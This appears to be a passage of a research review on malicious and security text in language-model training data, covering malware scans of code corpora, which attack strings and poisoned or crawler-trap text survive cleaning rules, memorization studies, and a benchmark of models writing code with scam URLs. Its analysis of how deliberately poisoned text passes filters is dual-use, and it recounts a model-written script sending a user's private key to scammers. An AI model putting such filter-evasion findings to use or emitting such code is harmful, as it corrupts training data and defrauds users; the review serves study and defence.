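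Plain text is the most commonly flagged file type, with 13,281 files, followed by HTML (11,336), JavaScript (10,210) and VBScript (7,947). Another 2,736 flagged files are in Markdown, a format that programmers use mostly for documentation. Some of the text and Markdown files are presumably notes or write-ups that quote malicious code, like the Polish article in OSCAR. Lozhkov and colleagues don't report a manual check that would show how many.

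The signature counts come from the unfiltered code, and the pipeline's other filters would have removed many of the flagged files even without the scan. The pipeline keeps plain-text files only if they have names such as "readme" or "notes", and HTML files only if they have a minimum share of visible text. The HTML rule and a cap on HTML volume together cut the number of HTML files from 90 million to 5 million. The pipeline also removes files with long stretches of encoded data, a common way to disguise malware. So the 0.009% figure describes the collected code better than it describes the scan's effect on the final training set.

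The scan covered source code, notebooks, and discussions of bugs and proposed changes on GitHub, but not documentation, scientific papers, mathematical web pages, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow or a small set of high-quality texts. The unscanned sources supply about 68 billion of the 913 billion distinct tokens in the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model, or 7.5%. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is likely to contain SQL injection strings in posts about how to prevent such attacks.

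Even scanning everything would provide little evidence about probes. A signature has to be distinctive, but a typical probe is only a few characters long and resembles ordinary code or a textbook example. Any signature for it would constantly trigger false alarms, so a careful supplier would omit it or rate it unreliable, and Lozhkov and colleagues excluded unreliable signatures. The scanner can also miss new or disguised malware and the vulnerable code in The Stack v2.

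### What dataset makers report

The reports on StarCoder and The Stack v2 give the scanning tool and the number of files removed, which is unusually specific. Much of the public information about scans of web text comes from users who noticed a red label and asked about it.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) wrote some of the first documentation of C4, beginning with where its text came from. C4's cleaning rules are public, and none of those that Yu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) list in *PRIMUS* is about malicious content, but some remove attack text anyway. C4 drops lines that mention JavaScript or don't end in a punctuation mark, and it drops any document containing a curly bracket, which is common in code. Yu and colleagues, who work for the security company Trend Micro, used C4's rules to clean a collection of cybersecurity text but switched off the punctuation and bracket rules.

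When asked about the flags, OSCAR's maintainers looked into them and planned to add an explanation to the dataset's description. They did not say they would delete anything. Some corpora, by contrast, include attack text on purpose. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained a cybersecurity assistant on material that includes a well-known collection of example payloads.

| Corpus | How its makers dealt with malicious or security text | Source |
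|---|---|---|
| C4 | General cleaning rules, some of which remove code | Yu and colleagues |
| RedPajama | Kept C4's flagged English files | cwallenwein |
| OSCAR | Investigated some flags and planned a note for users | GetzPro |
| FineWeb | Exempted from the platform's malware scan | *Exact copy of this dataset on HuggingFace* |
| The Stack v1.2 | Removed 654 flagged files | Li and colleagues |
| The Stack v2 | Scanned most sources and removed 59,442 files | Lozhkov and colleagues |
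| PRIMUS | Collected security text, including descriptions of malware | Yu and colleagues |
| RedSage | Collected security text, including example payloads | Suryanto and colleagues |

None of these makers reports a count of scanner probes. The two code collections come closest to an audit of malicious content, but their makers report only how many files matched malware signatures.

### How much security writing FineWeb contains

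Both cybersecurity teams also searched FineWeb for text about security, which gives a rough idea of how much deliberate security writing a general web corpus contains. Yu and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate their own security collection from random FineWeb documents, then used it to score every document in FineWeb from 0 to 1. To choose a cut-off, they took 50 texts from each range of scores and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether they were about cybersecurity. Below a score of 0.003, fewer than half of the texts were about cybersecurity. The 20.3 million documents above that score contained 15.3 billion tokens.

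Suryanto and colleagues used a newer classifier and found about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens. That is 0.6% of FineWeb's roughly 15 trillion tokens, compared with 0.1% for the earlier classifier's result.

The sixfold gap probably has more to do with how each team decided what counted as security text than with FineWeb itself. Only 1.21 billion of the 15.3 billion tokens Yu and colleagues selected score above 0.9, so the classifier was less sure about most of the selection. Many of these less certain texts are off topic, and some security texts must have scored below the cut-off. The classifier was also trained on a somewhat odd mix of examples. Of the 675,000, 83% are short descriptions of vulnerabilities, and another 11% are pages from security companies' websites, which may include product descriptions and company profiles.

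Pages about security include antivirus advertisements and news stories about data breaches, which need not quote any attack. The share of FineWeb with actual attack strings must therefore be smaller than the share about security, perhaps much smaller, but neither team measured it. The security share is still large compared with the traces in raw archives. It is 0.1% to 0.6%, or 1,000 to 6,000 tokens per million, while Carbol and Stegrell found general SQL error messages on 34 pages per million. Tokens and pages aren't the same unit, but if even a few percent of the security writing quotes an attack, a model may well be trained on more payloads in explanations than in error messages.

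Scanner residue would hardly show up in these selections because the classifiers sort documents by topic. They would still label a holiday photo page as being about a holiday if one of its comments contained a probe.

When Yu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their 15.3 billion tokens of security text, only 2.57 billion remained. FineWeb's makers had removed duplicates within each Common Crawl archive but not between archives, because models trained on the result performed better in their tests. On average, a model trained on all of FineWeb would process each of these security texts about six times in nearly the same form.

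The later token counts for RedSage include text that has nothing to do with security. Suryanto and colleagues mixed their 89.8 billion tokens with general educational text, removed duplicates from the mixture and were left with 46.8 billion. They divided this into 20 parts by date and stopped training after five, or 11.7 billion tokens, to save computing costs.

Both teams added hand-picked sources because the web text alone wasn't reliable or complete enough. Yu and colleagues' experts drew on underground forums and honeypots (decoy systems that record real attacks), though most of the resulting entries are short descriptions. Suryanto and colleagues included 4,032 documents on offensive skills, totaling 37.8 million tokens. Besides the example payloads, these cover hacking techniques and accounts of penetration tests, in which a security expert attacks a system with its owner's permission.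 They average about 9,500 tokens each, long enough to explain what an attack string does.

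## What cleaning pipelines remove and what they keep

Today's cleaning rules were designed mainly to remove menus, spam and gibberish. But several of them delete text because of its symbols, line endings or length, so they may also remove attack text, which is often short and full of symbols. Nobody has published a survival rate for scanner probes, so the published rules are the best guide to what happens to them. The nearest measurement comes from a November 2026 study of text and code that people generate to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data.

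### Rules about symbols, lines and length

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues wrote C4's rules after finding that most of the text in Common Crawl's WET files was gibberish or boilerplate, including error messages (*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). C4 drops any page that contains a curly bracket or has fewer than five sentences. It keeps a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. It also removes lines that mention JavaScript, to filter out warnings telling visitors to turn it on.

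Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the most important of these rules in *The FineWeb Datasets* by training small models on the filtered text. The line-ending rule helped most but removed about 30% of all tokens, so they left it out of FineWeb. They adopted a milder rule, which deletes a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. They kept the curly bracket rule, which removed only 2.8% of tokens. Another FineWeb rule deletes a page if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, and another does so if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

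FineWeb also uses the rules that DeepMind designed for its language model Gopher. As *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes them, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words and contain at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". At least 80% of its words must contain a letter. The letter rule is the most likely to remove pages with a lot of code or attack strings, but its strictness depends on how the software splits text into words. A code sample has many more words without letters if the software counts every bracket and operator as a word.

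These rules remove a lot of text. *FLUX* (2026) reports that, in part of a 2025 Common Crawl archive, a language filter removed most of the pages and Gopher's quality rules then removed 12.6 million documents, including 9.0 million for having too few words and 2.4 million under the letter rule. The short documents averaged about 50 tokens and those removed under the letter rule about 950, so the letter rule removed almost five times as much text. For the training data of a recent open model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that length filters removed 40% of the documents and symbol filters another 22%. About 15% were left after all the rule-based and language filtering.

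Most of these rules keep or delete a whole page. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a multilingual corpus that applies similar rules to each text node, or block of text within a page. They drop a block if it contains a curly bracket, more than two angle brackets or the word "javascript", or if more than a third of its characters aren't letters. This should work much better for scanner residue, because the rules can remove a comment containing a probe and keep the rest of the page. They would also remove many of the code samples from a security tutorial.

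### Learned classifiers and duplicate removal

Li, Fang and colleagues built DCLM-baseline starting from the rules of an older corpus, RefinedWeb (*DataComp-LM*, 2024). *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that quality filtering removed 24% of the documents that had passed the language check. DCLM-baseline adds a much stricter step, a simple classifier that scores every remaining document and keeps the top 10%.

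Li, Fang and colleagues trained this classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from a collection of instructions with answers and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The other half were random web pages. The classifier therefore favours text that answers a question or explains something.

FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version of FineWeb, filtered by a classifier for educational value. Penedo and colleagues had a language model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained the classifier on most of those ratings, and kept the documents that scored at least 3. They told the rating model to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour very technical pages. That instruction should lower the score of an advanced exploit write-up. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted programming text better than one trained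 on FineWeb, so the classifier doesn't reject all technical writing.

To find duplicates, FineWeb breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 hashes (short numerical fingerprints) from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight hashes match in at least one group. If they share a fraction s of their sequences, the probability that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 77% for documents that share 75% of their sequences and 5% for documents that share 50%.

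If two 300-word pages are identical except for a ten-word probe in the middle of one, they are about 94% similar. FineWeb would almost certainly treat them as duplicates and keep one at random, so the probe may survive. C4 looks for repeated three-sentence passages, and most probes are shorter than that. DCLM-baseline's method compares paragraphs as well as documents, so it might remove a repeated probe that forms its own paragraph, if the paragraph meets the minimum length.

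Stricter duplicate removal can raise the share of strange text. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their archives together, an archive from 2013 lost about 90% of its text. The remaining 10% was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted passages. Neglected pages with scanner residue may well have no duplicates elsewhere, in which case they would also remain.

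### A probe saved as a comment

Suppose a scanner leaves a short probe under a holiday photo. The rest of the page has 300 words of caption and friendly comments, and 285 of those words contain at least one letter. Nobody has run this case or the next two through a pipeline, so their outcomes are inferred from the rules.

C4 would probably delete a probe and keep the rest of the page. Few probes end with sentence punctuation, and many contain no spaces, so they may count as only one or two words. If the probe contains a curly bracket, though, both C4 and FineWeb delete the whole page.

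Without a curly bracket, the probe is unlikely to affect whether FineWeb keeps the page. It would have to add 57 words without letters to push the page below the 80% limit, and most probes are far shorter. The extractor may drop the comment section before any of these rules apply, but if it doesn't, the probe stays whenever the page is kept. A photo page with only a caption would often fail the 50-word minimum anyway.

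A scanner that posts the same comment repeatedly is easier to catch. If it leaves a 40-character probe 25 times on one page, FineWeb's rule on repeated lines should delete the page unless the page has more than about 8,600 characters of other text.

DCLM-baseline would most likely reject the page because holiday comments don't resemble an explanation, and it would probably do so even without the probe. Under both FineWeb and DCLM-baseline, then, probes in comments should survive about as often as the pages they are on, except where the extractor removes them.

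### A database error page

If a page contains only a database error, length rules should remove it from all three web corpora. The message is usually one or two sentences long, while C4 requires at least five sentences and the Gopher rules require at least 50 words.

An error message printed in the middle of a normal shop or news page is more likely to survive filtering. C4 keeps the message if it ends with sentence punctuation, and FineWeb keeps it with the rest of the page. Some sites print the same warning for every failed query, and repetition filters may remove those pages.

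Duplicate removal probably matters more for error messages than for comments. Carbol and Stegrell found general SQL errors on about 13 pages per affected domain. When a site shows little except the same broken template at many addresses, FineWeb's deduplication should reduce those pages to one or a few. The number of affected pages would then fall much more than the number of affected sites.

Many of the matches in that search were forum threads and help pages about SQL errors, which should survive more often. They contain enough ordinary sentences to pass the length and letter rules, and a clear answer to a programmer's question is similar to the text that the DCLM classifier scores highly. Cleaning therefore probably increases the share of the remaining SQL errors that are quoted messages. Someone could check this by running the 108,004 matching pages through the public pipelines and sorting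 the pages that remain by hand.

### A security tutorial

C4's filters are likely to remove much or all of a tutorial on cross-site scripting. They delete the whole page if a code sample contains a curly bracket. Otherwise, they drop every line that mentions JavaScript, including sentences that explain the attack, and most lines of code, because those don't end in the required punctuation. A tutorial on SQL injection is more likely to survive, since SQL queries seldom need curly brackets. In either case, the filters may keep the explanation of a payload but remove the payload itself.

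FineWeb does not remove individual lines for their endings, so a tutorial that passes its filters usually keeps its examples. But a tutorial can fail the letter rule, which requires at least 80% of a page's words to contain a letter. If a tutorial has 600 words of prose, all containing a letter, and half the words in its code have none, it fails once it has more than 400 words of code. An article that quotes two or three short payloads should pass easily, while a long list of payloads with brief notes probably won't. This would fit with the billions of tokens of security text in FineWeb.

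The DCLM classifier should like a clear tutorial, but the classifier only sees pages that have passed the letter rule.

Tutorials that these pipelines reject can still enter training data through a separate corpus of web pages containing code. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes such a corpus, with 428 billion tokens, which recovers tutorials and question-and-answer threads among other pages. Its developers selected code pages from Common Crawl, converted them to text with a browser that preserves the layout of code, and used a language model to remove clutter while keeping every code snippet. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports training on this corpus three times, which made it the largest source of code in the model's first training phase.

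*Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) uses a similar approach. It starts from pages with preformatted blocks, trains classifiers to separate code from text such as poems and song lyrics, and relaxes the English filter because code lowers a page's language score. Neither project reports how much security writing it recovered, but a page that explains an attack with working code is the kind both try to recover. A classifier for code pages should reject a photo page with one stray probe.

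### Tests with crawler traps and faulty text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors for website owners to pass on to crawlers. They also generated pages with Nepenthes and Iocaine, two crawler traps that serve an endless series of meaningless linked pages. They ran all of this, along with real text and code for comparison, through their own reproductions of four public pipelines.

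| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty text from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generator trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes pages, generator trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
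| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb removes the faulty text more often than it removes ordinary English pages, while C4 removes the two at about the same rate. Of the raw pages that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb and 46.8% survived C4. The faulty text survives both pipelines more often than the raw crawl as a whole because only 28% of the raw pages were in English, and the pipelines reject the others for their language.

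Zhang and colleagues attribute 97.2% of FineWeb's removals of faulty text to Gopher's letter rule, so the errors aren't why FineWeb removes so much. Most of Poison Fountain's text looks like technical documentation, and the rule removes real documentation even more often than the faulty text. C4 doesn't use the letter rule, which would explain why it keeps about half of both kinds of text. FineWeb and C4 both use the curly bracket rule, so that rule can't explain the difference.

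The result for real documentation is the closest thing to a test of the security tutorial. It supports the idea that the letter rule is a serious obstacle to technical pages, but 0.3% is probably too low an estimate for tutorials in general. The 2,000 documents came from only seven open-source projects, and a blog post about an attack often has more prose around its code than a software manual does.

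Learned classifiers were no better at recognising errors. A classifier that gives higher scores to an explanatory style will do so even when the explanation is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues applied the DCLM classifier without the rules that normally come before it, 42.6% of the faulty text scored high enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also gave the faulty text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb documents, 1.21 against 1.14, though both are far below the cut-off of 3.

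The reproductions aren't exact. Documents already in FineWeb should pass FineWeb's rules, but about 15% failed the reproduced version. The DCLM figures need even more caution. The real DCLM-baseline kept 1.6% of its starting tokens (3.8 trillion of 240 trillion), while the reproduction kept 0.2% of raw documents. Counting tokens rather than documents may explain some of the gap, but the reproduction could also be too strict. The DCLM percentages are also based on very few surviving documents, with one faulty text (0.1%) and about four raw pages (0.2%).

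### Faulty code in StarCoder2's pipeline

The pipeline that Lozhkov and colleagues built for StarCoder2 allows far more symbols in code files, requiring only that letters make up at least 25% of a file's characters in most programming languages. For most languages, it removes files whose lines average more than 100 characters or whose longest line has more than 1,000. It also removes files marked as automatically generated, and text files with more than 512 lines, which would include many scanner logs and long payload lists.

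These rules kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw code from GitHub. Reviewers checked a sample by hand and found mistakes in 66.5% of the code before filtering and 65.2% of what remained, so the pipeline hardly changed the share of faulty files. Zhang and colleagues report that 99.7% of this code was syntactically valid and that it had fewer unresolved references to external libraries than the real code in The Stack.

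This test assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's code doesn't come from web pages. The stages Zhang and colleagues list also omit the malware scan that StarCoder2's makers ran. A malware scanner probably wouldn't flag most of these files, because a program with inverted logic isn't malware. The result is more informative about vulnerable code, which also looks normal and compiles. It suggests that these rules would leave most security flaws in place.

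### From Common Crawl to FineWeb

Some of this material has already reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues searched the six Common Crawl archives from January to June 2026 for pages from eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated content. They found 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's homemade trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. If each archive was about as large as the one from October 2026, that is about 0.04 documents per million pages. Carbol and Stegrell's five web-shell phrases were similarly rare.

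The total excludes another 4,353 distinct documents that Common Crawl stored from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in the study's data had disclosed those sites. It also misses any site whose owner runs these tools without telling anyone. All three addresses with captures belonged to the tools' own developers, so the search provides little evidence of how often crawlers find traps on other people's sites.

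FineWeb's rules kept 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages, compared with 5.6% to 6.7% of those generated in the laboratory. They kept 69.1% of the pages from the homemade trap. Zhang and colleagues traced the variation between traps to page format, since none of the rules checks whether the text makes sense.

They then searched the released FineWeb corpus. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in 2025, early enough for FineWeb to include them. Two Common Crawl archives contained 36 of these pages, and one maze page appeared among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those archives. At a survival rate of 3.0%, about one of the 36 pages would be expected to remain. A single page can't confirm the rate precisely, but it shows that meaningless generated text can pass the real pipeline and not only a reproduction of it. FineWeb's language filter classified the page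 as English with 98.5% confidence.

### Can deliberate material stand in for scanner residue?

A trap or poisoning service usually supplies the whole document, while a scanner typically leaves a fragment on a page that somebody else wrote. Most of the cleaning rules judge whole pages, so whether a probe in a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. The 13.0% survival rate for faulty text in FineWeb depends on the vocabulary and layout of that text, so the 33.2% rate for ordinary English pages is probably a better starting point for probes. Even that may be too high, because extraction can remove the comments and neglected guestbooks may be lower in quality than the average page.

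The wording also differs. Poison Fountain produces fluent documentation and news, and Nepenthes imitates ordinary prose, while many probes are strings of code and punctuation. C4's line rules should remove such strings more often than generated sentences. The faulty text is a somewhat better substitute for error messages and tutorials, since some of these pages are also long and technical. The safest conclusion to carry over is that these pipelines filter text by its form, so a quoted payload and a live one in the same position on the same page should get the same treatment.

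Site owners and developers can also change what a trap serves if it stops working. Zhang and colleagues counted 11 new versions of Poison Fountain between February and June 2026. Scanner makers have no reason to care whether their test strings end up in a language model. Deliberately planted material may therefore get better at passing filters while scanner residue stays much the same.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, HALFLIFE, that found signs of comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 Common Crawl pages. At that rate, the October 2026 archive would contain about 73 million such pages. This is a rough upper limit on the number of pages with probes left through comment systems the study could recognise, but it leaves out user profiles and homemade guestbooks. It also doesn't show how many of the 73 million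 pages a scanner has ever written to.

Graf and colleagues also examined what happens when a language model rewrites a corpus before training, as some developers do to get cleaner text. Rewriting removed the less natural kinds of inserted text but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. A stray probe under a holiday photo is closer to the less natural kinds, so a rewrite would probably drop it. A payload in a tutorial is part of the page's subject, so a rewrite might well repeat it. Nobody has tested either case, and the result may depend on the rewriting instructions. For example, an instruction to preserve every code snippet could keep the probe in the text.

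## Whether models memorize and reproduce such strings

A model doesn't memorize everything it trains on, so it may never reproduce a probe that survives cleaning. Researchers have measured word-for-word copying of books, licences, personal data and source code, but apparently not of scanner probes. The closest studies are an attempt to extract training code from StarCoder2 and an audit of malicious URLs in code generated by commercial models.

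### What counts as extractable

The usual test for verbatim memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string s that directly follows a k-token passage p in the training data is extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs exactly s when given p. The model must use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Researchers still use this test. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), for example, applies a version in which p and s have the same length.

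The test is hard to apply to probes because they are so short. Carlini and colleagues used strings of 50 tokens, or about 127 characters, and many probes are only a fraction of that length. A tester could use a shorter string, but the model is then more likely to produce it without having memorized it. A tester could also include the text that follows the probe, but a failure might then only mean that the model didn't memorize that later text.

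Exact matching is also a strict test. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, rechecked strings from a public list of text that the Pythia models had memorized, and 10 to 20% of them failed the exact-match test. They attribute the failures to small numerical differences between computers. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports a passage whose measured probability was zero for an exact copy but 0.86 for a copy with at most five small edits. The looser measure is often more relevant for attack text, since a payload with a different number may work just as well.

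### Repetition, size and context

Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on The Pile. Three things made extraction more likely:

- Repetition. The models rarely reproduced strings that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, up to about 900.
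- Model size. A model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test strings.
- Context. The largest model reproduced 33% of the strings when given the preceding 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many repeated strings. They estimate that the largest model memorized at least 1% of The Pile as a whole.

Since the researchers didn't control which strings were repeated, frequent strings might have been easier to predict for other reasons. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by inserting texts into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with the number chosen at random for each text. They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. More copies led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer of them. But the same number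 of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data.

Memorization also depended on when the texts appeared in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. When they inserted the texts only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run.

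Eichin and colleagues suggest why some strings need so many copies to be memorized. In the Pythia models, training on other text kept weakening what the model had learned of strings that occurred more than five times, so it had to keep relearning them. This happened much less with memorized strings that had five copies or fewer. The analysis covered only 32 strings of each kind and excluded code, so it's unclear whether attack strings behave the same way.

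A string that appears only once or twice can still be memorized, particularly by a large model. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorted the strings memorized by Pythia models into frequent, predictable and rare ones. Rare strings made up 4.5% of those memorized by the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, and 11.3% of those memorized by the largest, with 12 billion. Unusual tokens made a rare string harder to memorize, so random identifiers should be harder to memorize too.

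All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones. Larger models should memorize more from the same number of copies, but they also train on much more text, which reduces memorization.

### A prediction for scanner residue

A scanner's default test string is the same wherever the scanner runs, so it may appear on thousands of sites. Other probes contain a random marker, which lets the scanner recognise its own input later, and each marker normally appears on only one site. Nobody seems to have tested how well models memorize either kind, so the prediction below is based on the experiments above.

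Fixed strings should be much easier to memorize, provided they are common enough. When Wei and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, they began to detect word-for-word memorization of Wikipedia passages at 16 copies. If only relative frequency mattered, a string would need about 2,400 copies to reach the same threshold in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb. This figure is very rough because it extrapolates to a corpus 150 times as large and ignores differences in model size. But some strings, such as the most copied API key in Leon's scan, are far more common than that in raw crawls.

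Removing duplicates probably wouldn't do much to reduce memorization of fixed probes. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier research in which removing repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold, but many such methods only remove repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, and a typical probe is shorter.

The text around a probe also affects what the model can learn. Wei and colleagues inserted each text as a separate document, whereas a probe in a guestbook follows unrelated text that differs by site. The model has little chance to learn when a probe will appear, but it can still learn how a probe continues once it has started. A fair test would therefore give the model the first half of a probe, not just the guestbook entries before it.

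Many probes fall between the two extremes, with a fixed template and a small random part. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied near-copies of this kind in *Mosaic Memory*. They inserted ten versions of a 100-token sequence into books, trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on them, and tried to tell from its predictions which sequences it had seen. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, and ten versions with four tokens replaced in each scored 0.87. Even with 32 tokens replaced, the score was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

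A model could thus learn the template from many near-copies without learning any particular random marker. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't prevent this, since the probes all differ. However, the experiment used sequences longer than most probes and tested whether the model recognised them, which is easier than reproducing them.

Entirely random strings should be the hardest to memorize, but even these can appear more than once in a corpus such as FineWeb, which can include the same page from several archives. A neglected guestbook that appears in 20 archives could contribute 20 copies of the same random string, which is still very few in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

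### Extracting training code from StarCoder2

StarCoder2 is a good subject for an extraction study because its makers published its training data. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, took 1,000 Java samples from The Stack v2, each 300 tokens long and with more than three duplicates in the training data. They gave the model up to 250 tokens of each sample and checked whether it produced the last 50 exactly.

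The largest version, with 15 billion parameters, completed 54.9% of the samples when given 250 tokens and 45.5% when given 100. The smallest, with 3 billion, completed 48.3% and 38.9%. Salerno and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 other Java files. Afterwards the largest model completed 23.5% of the original samples with 250 tokens and 15.5% with 100.

The 54.9% rate applies to repeated code, so it doesn't mean that StarCoder2 memorized over half of its training data. The drop after fine-tuning also overstates how much the model forgot, because its output was often still similar to the original. On a measure of overlap between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, the largest model's score with 100 tokens fell only from 0.71 to 0.54.

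Two of the researchers sorted the samples by content and kept the 899 on which they agreed. The table gives the share that the largest model completed, apparently from 100-token prompts.

| Content | Samples | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 164 | 81% | 29% |
| Licences | 124 | 76% | 12% |
| Program logic | 388 | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 173 | 30% | 9% |
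| Test code | 50 | 8% | 8% |

None of these categories is for attack text, but the high rate for stored data may also apply to scanner strings. A security tool may keep its test strings in a long list, and people copy such lists from project to project. A model might therefore memorize a scanner's strings more easily from the scanner's source code than from the guestbooks where the scanner left them. The study covered only Java, and Salerno and colleagues don't report whether any sample came from a security tool.

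The same study gives some evidence that models reproduce duplicated samples more often. Salerno and colleagues counted how often each sample appeared in the fine-tuning files and tested the largest model after three passes through them. It completed 7.5% of the samples that appeared once, 35.2% of those that appeared twice and 54.4% of those that appeared three times. These rates can't be applied to pretraining, where each string is a much smaller part of the data and the model usually doesn't see the whole corpus three times.

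Before training on the files, the model could already complete 30.0% of the samples that appeared more than three times, even though the files' collectors had removed near-duplicates of code in The Stack. Licences seem to explain much of this. In another set of 917 samples, the smallest model completed 120 before fine-tuning, and 107 of those were licences, whose text it had probably memorized from other files. But a correct completion isn't always evidence of memorization, because some Java is so regular that a model can predict the next 50 tokens without having seen them.

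### Malicious addresses in generated code

An extraction test gives the model a piece of its own training data, which an ordinary user would rarely do. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) instead examines what happens when developers make normal requests, checking the code that commercial models write for addresses of scam websites. These addresses are live malicious content, not scanner residue, but the study is one of the few large tests of whether models pass on harmful strings from the web.

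An incident in November 2024 prompted the study. A user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency on a particular trading platform, and the script sent the user's private key to a scam service. The user lost about $2,500. The scammers had spread documentation for their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers trust.

Chen and colleagues started from two lists of known scam addresses and found 28,570 pages that were still accessible. They had three language models write about 265,000 coding prompts based on these pages. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for each prompt. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.2% to 5.9% depending on which model wrote the prompts and which wrote the code.

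Three commercial services checked the addresses, and a program counted as malicious if any service flagged any address in it. This rule catches more scams than requiring agreement would, but it also includes false alarms from all three services. A service may still list a legitimate site that hackers once took over, for example. It may also miss a new scam that nobody has reported yet. Chen and colleagues believe both kinds of error are rare, but don't give a measured error rate.

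The rate for everyday programming requests is presumably much lower than even 4.24%. The models that wrote the prompts had instructions to make them specific enough to lead to the scam page, so every prompt was about something that a scammer offered.

#### The benchmark of selected prompts

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from the 3,150 prompts (1.2% of the total) for which all four models had produced malicious code. They took all 1,159 that didn't mention a known scam address and a random 400 of the 1,991 that did, then removed prompts that weren't realistic coding requests. This left 1,377, of which 342 mentioned a scam address.

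Seven models from 2025 produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of these prompts. Part of the difference comes from refusals, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's filters blocked 40% of the prompts. The last column therefore covers only the 637 prompts for which all seven models wrote code.

| Model | All 1,377 prompts | 637 prompts completed by all |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 25.6% |
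| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 41.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.3% | 49.1% |

The rates of 4% in 2024 and up to 47% in 2025 do not show that the problem grew, because they come from different sets of prompts. The 4% is for all 265,000 prompts, while the 47% is for a subset that Chen and colleagues selected so that the 2024 models' rate on it was 100%. They describe the benchmark as a stress test and warn against reading its rates as estimates of how often this happens in practice. A direct comparison would require the newer models' rates on all 265,000 prompts, which nobody has published.

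When Chen and colleagues ran the benchmark on GPT-4o again in November 2025, about two months after the first test, the rate fell to 50%. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. Some of the drop could also be due to chance, because a prompt entered the benchmark if it produced a scam address once, and a hosted model's answers can vary even on identical settings.

Reported figures for the benchmark vary. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes an earlier version with 1,559 prompts and rates of 12.7% to 43.8%. Chen and colleagues also had 1,559 prompts before they removed the unrealistic ones. All seven models are now more than a year old, and there seem to be no published results for models released in 2026.

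#### Whether the addresses came from training data

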